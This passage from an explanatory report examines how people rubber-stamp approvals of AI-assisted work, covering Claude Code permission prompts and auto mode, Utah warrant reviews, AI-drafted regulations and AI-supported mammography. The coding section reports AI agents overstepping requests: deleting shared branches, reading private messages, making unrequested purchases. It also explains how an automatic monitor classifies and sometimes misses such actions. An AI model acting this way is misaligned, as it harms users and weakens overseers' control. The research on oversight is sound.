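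The legal case for slower verification rests on the duty to do everything feasible to confirm that a target is military. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions states this duty. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined that treaty, but both accept an obligation to take feasible precautions. What is feasible depends partly on the time available. Planners who have had a building on file for years can check far more than a Patriot crew with one minute. If Maven saves analysts hours of collecting data, they can verify more, and the law arguably requires them to do so.

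Critics think that armies have used the time saved by AI to carry out more strikes. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. This is a serious objection to relying on a signature for each target, although how far it applies to Lavender depends on disputed facts about what checks officers made. Hudson (2026) points out in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Such a rule would slow strikes only after such harm, and it could stop the same bad data from causing another strike.

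More strikes don't necessarily end a war sooner. In late November, almost nine months after the first attacks, Iran was still striking at American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former American official quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), said that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory.

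## Permission prompts in AI coding tools

Companies that sell AI coding tools can record every approval their users give, and Anthropic has published figures for its tool, Claude Code. Neither Cigna nor the American or Israeli military has published logs of how its reviewers made each decision.

A coding agent works through a programming task on the user's computer by reading and changing files, running commands and looking at the results. A command is a line of text that makes the computer do something, such as test a program or delete a folder. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code originally asked permission by default before every file change and every command.

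Agents work in small steps, so one task can produce dozens of prompts. An agent fixing a bug might change some code, run the tests, find that one still fails and try something else. If each attempt needs approval for two file changes and three commands, ten attempts produce 50 prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, describes users who turned the prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session.

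The agent stops at each prompt until the user answers. Spending five seconds on each of 50 prompts takes only about four minutes, but someone has to be there to answer them. If the user goes to lunch for an hour after the third prompt, the agent waits at the fourth until they return. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one programmer said the prompts defeated the point of being faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

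### Approving commands and approving plans

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The tool can also present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of those plans. They therefore reject plans at 13 times the rate they reject individual actions.

One likely reason is that a plan is easier to judge than a command. It comes before the work, in ordinary language, and describes what the user cares about. A command may show very little of what it will do. A short command that runs a script, for example, looks routine, but the script could contain anything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the approval screens of various agents and finds that prompts for single commands, the most common kind, give the user the least information. A user also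 has more time for a plan. Ten minutes is enough to read one plan properly, but leaves only 12 seconds for each of 50 prompts.

The two rejection rates don't measure attention directly, though. A user may reject a plan just to change one step. Agents probably misjudge what someone wants much more often than they propose something destructive, so even a user who examined everything perfectly would reject plans at a higher rate than commands.

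We would also expect a high approval rate if most requests were safe. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, so the 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are approving requests without checking them.

Showing people fewer prompts may not be enough to make them more careful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an independent experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

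One group reviewed every action individually and blocked 59.6% of the seven bad ones. For a second group, an AI model approved eight of the requested actions and left ten to the person, including all seven bad ones. That group blocked 53.9% of the bad actions. A third group set rules in advance for actions such as spending money and deleting files. They saw about 11 prompts each, and their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the first group's. Unlike a trading firm's pre-set limits, 81% of their rules left the decision for later by requiring the assistant to ask each time.

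Cutting the prompts by almost half didn't make people stricter. The first group made all 18 decisions in only 142 seconds, so they may not have had time to get tired. But if users do pay more attention to plans, Yan's results suggest that the content of the plans matters more than the smaller number of prompts.

Plan review also can't replace checking what the agent does later. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared online copy, when the user may have meant only those on their own computer. A plan with that wording would have looked reasonable. It seems common for agents to exceed a request. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 51% named this as a reason they step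 in while an agent is working.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they supervised agents at four points: setting limits beforehand, agreeing on a plan, watching the work and reviewing the result. A developer who reads the plan carefully may still miss a bad command half an hour later.

### A trial with 1,053 testers

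To measure how many dangerous commands people stop, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

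The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to *auto mode*, its automatic check, in which an AI model decides whether each action may go ahead. Auto mode stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
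| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. With reviewers this inattentive, keeping the human prompts alongside the automatic check would cause many interruptions and add almost no protection.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in the session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline fits a survey by Salerno and colleagues, in which a third of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time.

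However, fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. Even early in the session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. If they had kept blocking 17% throughout, they would have stopped about 180 instead of 143, still far fewer than auto mode did. Some of the decline may also reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures compare different people, and those who click fastest are likely to reach their fiftieth prompt soonest.

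The most serious limitation is that the testers worked in a test environment, with none of their own projects at risk, so a dangerous command may not have seemed worth stopping. People say they are more careful when more is at stake. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 48% said they read permission requests carefully.

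Other survey results cast doubt on how much real stakes help. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported doing so more often than others for six of the seven types of action. Among developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more carelessly, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

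The trial was more realistic in one respect than the experiments with puzzles and fictional aliens, because bad requests were rare among many ordinary ones. This may partly explain why Anthropic's testers did so much worse than Yan's participants, who saw seven bad requests out of 18, all in plain language. The gap between 13.6% and 59.6% suggests that the design of an approval step can matter a great deal, though the tasks differed too much to show which feature was responsible.

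Anthropic also sells auto mode, the alternative that did better in the comparison. Clearly dangerous commands are probably easier for software to recognise than those whose danger depends on what the user wanted. In an earlier Anthropic test, auto mode let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions while working for Anthropic's staff. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is not "a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of important systems.

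The trial doesn't contradict that warning, because it compared auto mode with people who clicked through prompts, not people who read them carefully. It is good evidence that routine approval can be nearly worthless as a safeguard, but much weaker evidence that software is better than an attentive expert.

Anthropic's data from real use are weak evidence for the same conclusion. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, and had an AI model grade the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. If the safety software also flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, that would lower auto mode's percentage without reducing harm.

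### From asking each time to an automatic check

By the time Anthropic changed the default, many users had already turned off some or all of the permission prompts. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. About 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. For these users, auto mode added checking where there had been little or none.

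Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without further checks, because the user can see and undo the edits later. An AI model judges most other actions in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons more carefully about whatever the first flagged. When Anthropic tested this on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the second reduced that to 0.4%.

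If the check blocks something, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

Auto mode started as an option. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions, except for users who had already chosen another setting. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. The company promised to notify the administrators of large organisations before changing their default.

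This moves the user from in the loop to on the loop, but there may be nobody watching. In *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) quotes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. The agent worked until 5 a.m. and had three finished changes ready for him in the morning. An engineer at the software company Gusto still checks each action by hand when the agent is working on live infrastructure. Anthropic also recommends that users review such high-stakes changes themselves.

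Running commands in a *sandbox* also removes prompts, and it relies less on an AI model's judgement. A sandbox is a closed-off part of the computer, and commands inside it can't affect anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites Anthropic's finding that letting commands run freely in a sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%. At that rate, a task with 50 prompts would have eight, and the user could spend about six times as long on each without slowing the task, provided someone had set up the sandbox correctly.

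### Whether auto mode makes programmers faster

Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default, according to Vorwerck. The gain in finished work is much smaller. Anthropic reports that auto mode users among its Team and Enterprise customers submit about 25% more *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a shared program that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. If auto mode caused the whole difference and nothing else changed, the prompts had been taking up a fifth of the time needed for each pull request.

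However, the 25% isn't a reliable estimate of auto mode's effect, because users chose whether to adopt it. Programmers who run agents all day see the most prompts, so they have the most reason to switch, and they would probably submit more pull requests even without it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a mid-sized software company, shows how large this kind of bias can be. Before adopting AI tools, the early adopters were already submitting far more pull requests than their colleagues, a gap of nearly two standard deviations. The researchers therefore compared each developer's output before and after adoption, using colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to account for other trends. They estimated an immediate gain of about 12%, which grew as developers used the tools more. The study covers AI coding tools in general, so it doesn't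 give the right figure for auto mode. Anthropic could get a much better estimate by making auto mode the default for a random half of users first.

### Code review as the next queue

Without permission prompts, a person still reviews the finished code. An agent that works overnight can leave that person several pull requests to read in the morning.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Merging a pull request adds its changes to the shared program. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, output per developer had roughly doubled. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

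| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests (before = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| Number of people reviewing (before = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were 310 afterwards. The number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers thus handled the extra load mostly by approving without comment. Some of those approvals may have been rubber-stamping, but a good change may also need no comment.

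The remaining human review still caused delays. Pull requests the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than similar-sized ones by the same author in the same month. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by letting some work skip human review, not by getting people to review faster.

They found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a study of five coding agents in popular open-source projects, likewise found that the agents' code had no more security warning signs than human code and needed no more follow-up work per line. Some of the lost review may therefore have been catching few problems. But these measures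 can miss problems that take longer to appear, such as code that nobody on the team understands well enough to repair.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company, conducted in July and August 2026. Keeping up with reviews had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%. Since AI-assisted coding began, 47% had more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19% had done so less often. One developer said of the people waiting for a decision that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

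Most of those surveyed thought that AI tools made their reviewing better and faster, but people who used AI for reviewing had no less trouble keeping up than people who didn't. The most overloaded reviewers may be the most likely to use AI, so this doesn't show that the tools are useless. Newman and colleagues did the research at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, but the result doesn't help promote those tools. Only about 9% of the developers they contacted responded, and those with strong feelings about reviewing may have been more likely to answer.

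More careful code review wouldn't make up for careless approval of actions, because a command that deletes a database or sends a password to the wrong place may leave no trace in the finished code. Developers who review code carefully also don't seem to be more careful about approving actions. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

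## Search warrants and AI-drafted regulations

Users of Claude Code approve almost all of its permission prompts. Judges in Utah approved police requests for search warrants at a similarly high rate between 2017 and 2020, often within three minutes, without any AI recommendation. Because a warrant needs only one signature, a judge's quick approval lets police search sooner. Drafting a federal regulation very quickly still leaves most of the wait, since the regulation also needs several approvals and a period for public comment.

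### Three minutes for a search warrant

The US Constitution generally requires police to get a warrant before searching a home. An officer writes an affidavit, a sworn statement of the facts, and a judge decides whether it shows *probable cause*, a reasonable basis for believing the search will find evidence of a crime. In Utah, the officer fills in an online template, and the system alerts the judge on call.

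De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants*, analysed that system's records of 33,465 applications from 28 March 2017 to 29 January 2020. Judges approved 93% on first submission and 98% eventually, not counting applications that officers withdrew. The median review took three minutes and three seconds, and 3,684 reviews (11%) took a minute or less.

The recorded time ran from when the judge opened the application to the decision. It included any interruptions and the time spent preparing the warrant, so judges may have spent less time reading than the figure suggests. It excluded the time the application waited unopened, which is part of approval latency. Techdirt's *Disrupting The Fourth Amendment* (2018) gives approval times for an earlier set of 8,400 Utah warrants, and those times seem to include this wait. Judges approved more than half of those warrants within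 ten minutes, so there was little human delay to remove.

The Utah judiciary disputes the study. In a statement to KSL NewsRadio for *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), it said that it had pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication, and that its own data show an average of about 12 minutes per review. That is closer to the study's results than it sounds, because the study's own mean was about nine minutes after the researchers removed 17 extreme cases. A mean of 12 minutes is also compatible with half of all reviews taking three minutes or less, since a few very long reviews, some of them probably applications that a judge opened and forgot, pull the mean well above the median.

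Judges reviewed warrant applications quickly even before the process went online. In a 1985 study cited by De Figueiredo and colleagues, researchers observed 84 warrant proceedings, which took a median of two minutes and 12 seconds. Automation bias can't explain that speed, but other pressures might. The judge hears only from the police and probably never learns whether the search found anything. In Utah, the judge on call also has to make urgent decisions about arrests, bail and protective orders.

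The number of warrants is a less convincing excuse for fast review. The average judge reviewed 281 applications in 34 months, so spending ten more minutes on each would have taken 47 hours, or about 83 minutes a month. But the work was spread very unevenly, and one judge who reviewed 4,015 applications would have needed another 669 hours.

Electronic systems also made it easier for police to apply for warrants. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that having to see a judge in person used to discourage officers from applying without strong evidence. Utah's rise from about 27 applications a day in 2017 to 37 in 2019 fits this argument, but de Figueiredo and colleagues think the growth of digital evidence also contributed.

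### Whether easy applications deserve quick approval

A quick approval can be sound. Probable cause is a low standard, officers have little reason to submit applications that will fail, and experienced judges know where to look for problems. Some applications are nearly identical, such as those for several suspects in one case. Others are urgent and routine, such as requests to test a suspected drunk driver's blood before the alcohol disappears. Judges took a median of almost seven minutes to deny an application and under three to approve one, which suggests they slowed down when something looked wrong.

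The study partly supports this defence. De Figueiredo and colleagues read 231 randomly chosen approved applications and found only a few with very weak grounds. However, easy cases don't explain most of the speed. Leaving out drink-driving cases raised the median approval time by only 21 seconds, and leaving out resubmissions raised it by three seconds.

The quickest approvals weren't for shorter applications, either. Excluding drink-driving cases and resubmissions, judges approved 1,863 applications in a minute or less. The median time for these was 43 seconds, and their median length was 1,008 words, slightly longer than for approved applications in general. Skimming 1,008 words at 650 words a minute takes 93 seconds. The section that sets out the facts had a median of 438 words, which would take 40 seconds. In 43 seconds, a judge could have skimmed the facts alone, with almost no time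 left to think about them.

One judge took 46 seconds to approve a no-knock, night-time search that the officer had justified in nearly 2,700 words. Another approved a phone search in 39 seconds without noticing that the officer had filled in the form incorrectly. The warrant let police seize "[a] rose gold iPhone" with a clear case and a broken screen protector, but didn't say whose. The mistake was probably harmless, but anyone who had read the warrant would have caught it.

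In one district, the slowest judge took nine or ten times as long as the fastest to review applications. Some judges approved nearly every application, while others in the same district approved less than 80%. Police officers told the researchers that they often waited to apply until a more favourable judge was on duty. A careful reviewer may therefore achieve little if applicants can wait for a less careful one.

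Judges wouldn't catch every bad application even if they had more time to read. The judge who approved the raid in which police killed Breonna Taylor in Louisville in 2020 reportedly signed five no-knock warrants in 12 minutes. De Figueiredo and colleagues write that investigations later showed officers had lied to get the warrant. A judge could hardly have detected the lies from the text, but the application also gave little or no reason for entering without knocking, which a careful reader could have noticed.

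The researchers doubt that a minimum review time would help, because a judge could leave the application open until the timer ran out. They prefer random audits, in which other judges check a sample of past decisions.

### The plan to draft regulations with Gemini

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to write regulations. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that getting a draft rule out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of the meeting. He wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days.

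More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration the month before. The presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of writing regulations, and staff could do the rest. By Amdahl's law, that would make drafting five to ten times faster if Gemini's share took no time and nobody had to check it. In the demonstration, Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it lacked the text that would become law.

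Staff objected that writing rules requires expertise in the subject and in existing law, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. One said the presenter seemed to think their job would be to "proofread this machine product". Mike Horton, the department's former acting AI chief, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules. The department had lost almost 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers, so fewer people were left to check the drafts.

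The department didn't respond to ProPublica's questions about the plan. When ProPublica reported separately on the department's repeal of transport rules, a spokesperson said that "safety comes first" and that removing outdated rules helps the department enforce the important ones. A staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished in January. Two of the administration's technology officials doubted the department's claim to be leading the way, and one called it marketing.

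Other agencies use AI for parts of the same work. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes a Treasury Department tool that identifies regulations to repeal and drafts the documents.

### Which steps can go faster

Creating a regulation typically takes about a year, according to Government Executive (2025), and repealing one generally requires a new rule. The main steps are:

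1. *Drafting*: staff write the proposed rule and the reasons for it.
2. *Internal clearance*: the agency's lawyers, economists and senior officials approve the draft.
3. *White House review*: the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs examines significant rules. Executive Order 12866, issued in 1993, gave it up to 90 days in most cases.
4. *Public notice and comment*: the agency publishes the proposal and anyone may respond. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires this for most rules but sets no minimum period. The 1993 order recommended at least 60 days.
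5. *Final rule*: the agency considers the comments, answers the significant ones and revises the rule. A significant rule then goes back to the White House. After publication, there is normally a wait of at least 30 days before a rule takes effect.
6. *Court challenge*: people affected by the rule can ask a court to strike it down.

The table below divides a year among these steps, using illustrative durations. The middle column of days applies the department's 30-day target. The last column also assumes that AI helps staff answer the comments in 15 days and that the White House signs off in one day each time.

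| Step | What can shorten it | Old process | 30-day target | Other steps shortened too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting and internal clearance | AI drafting and quick sign-off | 120 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| First White House review | Quick sign-off | 45 days | 45 days | 1 day |
| Public comment | Neither | 60 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Answering comments and writing the final rule | AI drafting and quick sign-off | 65 days | 65 days | 15 days |
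| Second White House review | Quick sign-off | 45 days | 45 days | 1 day |
| Wait before the rule takes effect | Neither | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Total | | 365 days | 275 days | 137 days |
| Speedup | | 1 | 1.3 | 2.7 |

If Gemini produced the draft instantly, the 30-day target would fall by only 20 minutes, because people would spend almost all of the 30 days correcting and approving the draft. In this example, rubber-stamping the two White House reviews would save 88 days, nearly as many as the 90 saved by meeting the department's target.

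AI can help agencies process public comments faster, but it can't shorten the time the public needs to write them. In *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, Jones and Ünel expect AI to summarise comments much faster than the contractors agencies use now. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already analyses comments with a generative AI tool, according to a news report quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

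An agency can save more time by skipping the comment period, which doesn't require AI. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process* (2025) reports that agencies have repeatedly skipped it. In one case, President Trump signed an order loosening water limits on showerheads and declared that no comment period was necessary. The law allows exceptions, but an agency that claims one without good grounds risks losing in court.

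Hasty drafting carries a similar risk, because courts can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored important evidence or didn't explain its reasoning. Experts interviewed in Newhouse's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) warn that AI could make decisions harder to explain and defend. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation favours using AI to cut regulation, but its *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* says a court could well reject a final rule full of errors, even minor ones.

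If the old process produced rules that always survived in court, the 275-day version would save no time on average once about a third of its rules had to go through the whole process again. That doesn't count the time spent in court, which could easily exceed the 90 days saved. But an agency that thinks a challenge is unlikely still has a reason to hurry.

### One signature compared with many steps

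A judge's signature is usually the last independent check before a search. The resident doesn't know about the application and can't object. If prosecutors bring charges, the resident can challenge the warrant, but only after the search has happened, and this rarely works. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a study in which defendants got physical evidence excluded in only 0.69% of 7,500 criminal cases.

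Companies, unions and other groups can read a proposed regulation before it takes effect, point out mistakes and sue if the agency ignores them. A careless agency official is therefore less likely to be the last person who could have caught an error. These outside checks also cause much of the delay that AI can't remove.

Still, agencies may not take the comments very seriously. Jones and Ünel say that agencies have largely settled on a rule before they ask for comments, and then use the final version to prepare for litigation. If so, the comment period might expose a factual error without changing the policy much.

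Much faster drafting could also weaken the later checks by giving reviewers and the public too much to read. Zerzan said the department was "flooding the zone". If agencies sent the White House five times as many drafts, its reviewers would have to hurry or fall behind. The public would have five times as many proposals to read and no extra time to respond.

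## Breast screening: less reading time without hasty approval

White House reviewers who received five times as many draft rules could avoid hurrying if they knew which drafts needed little attention. In breast screening, software can estimate which mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) need little attention by scoring each one for its risk of cancer. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists who had these scores did 44% fewer readings than those without, and found 29% more cancers. This is the strongest evidence that AI can reduce the human work behind a decision without making the decision worse.

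### How the MASAI trial assigned readers

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. They either clear the woman or recall her for more tests, and difficult cases go to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together. For every 1,000 women screened, the second reader catches about 0.44 cancers that the first one misses, according to an estimate cited in the trial's first report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023). Screening finds cancer in only about five women in 1,000, so second readers spend nearly all their time on images of healthy breasts.

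The trial, called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), enrolled women at four Swedish sites between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer randomly assigned each woman to standard double reading or to the following procedure:

1. Transpara, a commercial AI program, gives the mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads it if the score is 1 to 9, and two read it if the score is 10.
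3. The radiologist sees the score and examines the image. If the score is 8 or higher, they then turn on marks that show where the AI found something suspicious.
4. The radiologist decides whether to recall the woman. For the riskiest 1% of scans, the instructions are to recall her unless the AI's finding is an obvious false alarm.

Transpara can't clear or recall anyone, so a person still makes that decision for every woman. But Transpara decides, without anyone's approval, which scans only one person will read.

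That would be dangerous if the scores were poor. Lång and colleagues reported how the cancers were distributed among the first 39,996 women in the AI group:

| Risk score | Readers | Women | Cancers found | Scans read per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The scans that scored 10 made up 7% of the total and contained 85% of the cancers found. At 50 scans an hour, a second reading of the scans that scored 1 to 7 would have taken about 609 hours, and the first reading had found only six cancers among them. The table can't show how many cancers the single readers missed. To find that out, the researchers had to wait to see which women later developed symptoms.

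### What the trial found

The figures below cover the whole trial. The counts come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and the last three rows come from the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). An *interval cancer* is one that screening didn't detect and a doctor diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of the last one. *Sensitivity* is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening caught, and *specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

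| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who didn't have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The reduction was 44% rather than 50% because some women in the AI group needed more than one reading. Two radiologists read the 3,800 high-risk scans and the 368 that Transpara failed to score, and each of the 2,023 consensus meetings counted as two more readings.

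The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, because a procedure that missed more cancers at screening should lead to more being diagnosed later. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided before the trial to accept the procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, so it narrowly passed.

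I put less weight on the extra cancers than on this result. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably wouldn't have caused symptoms before the next round. Finding them early may have helped some women, while others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade *in situ* cancers (ones that haven't spread into surrounding tissue), which are the most likely to be harmless. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the lowest grade. Later screening rounds should show how much the early detection helped.

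The trial also can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the marks. The scores removed the second reader from most scans, while the marks may have helped radiologists find more cancers. A hospital that used only the scores might save as many readings without finding any extra cancers.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, describes two other prospective studies that support the same conclusion. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, AI replaced one of two radiologists and cancer detection was no worse. In a Korean study, a single radiologist found 13.8% more cancers with AI support than without it.

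### Fewer readings or faster readings

MASAI measured the reduction in readings, but Lång and colleagues state that they didn't measure the time saved. They estimated it by assuming that a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour, or one every 72 seconds. At that rate, the 48,444 fewer readings in the full trial would save 969 hours.

If the AI's marks made each reading slower, the real saving would be smaller. But the control group had 1.8 times as many readings as the AI group, so the saving would disappear only if the average reading with AI took about 129 seconds instead of 72. The trial's saving therefore doesn't depend on radiologists reading faster.

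Other studies disagree about whether AI shortens each reading:

- In Singapore, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025) found that consultants took an average of 70 seconds per mammogram with AI and 81 without it. Junior residents saved about 20 seconds.
- RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, from the Radiological Society of North America, covers a 2025 experiment with 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms. They were more accurate with AI, but there was no evidence of a change in reading time.
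- In Germany, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) reports a median of 16 seconds for scans that the AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds for those it had left untagged. The median was 99 seconds when the AI asked a radiologist to reconsider a scan they had judged normal.

The German reading times come only from readings with AI, so they don't show how the tag itself affected speed. Scans that the software finds normal are probably easier for people to read too. But a radiologist who sees "normal" may also stop looking sooner, and the 16 seconds could partly reflect hasty approval.

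A large cut in readings may also save radiologists less time than it seems to. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (2026), a Norwegian study, calculated that halving the readings would have only a low to moderate effect on total workload. A reading takes 30 to 60 seconds, and the same radiologists also examine women with symptoms. At those speeds, the readings avoided in MASAI would have taken 400 to 800 hours. The trial also doesn't show whether women got their results sooner, because waiting time wasn't one of its outcomes.

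### When the AI is wrong

MASAI's results average over all the scans, including the great majority in which the AI did nothing to mislead the radiologist. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues studied what happens when the AI is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

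The first two columns of figures show how often the radiologists gave the correct rating. The other two combine those figures to show what overall accuracy would be if 30% of suggestions were wrong, as in the main part of the experiment, and if 1% were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Overall, 30% wrong | Overall, 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 79% |
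| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 81% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 82% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* reports that the most experienced group, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, got fewer than half of the ratings right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The mammograms with wrong suggestions were not the same ones as those with correct suggestions, so some of the gap in accuracy may come from differences in difficulty. A wrong rating also isn't always a missed cancer, because neighbouring categories can lead to the same decision about the patient.

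In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested the effect using mistakes made by a real AI. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases without AI, then again with it six weeks later. For the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. An eye tracker recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on those images. As in the pathology experiment, no group repeated the task without AI, so some of the change could have other causes.

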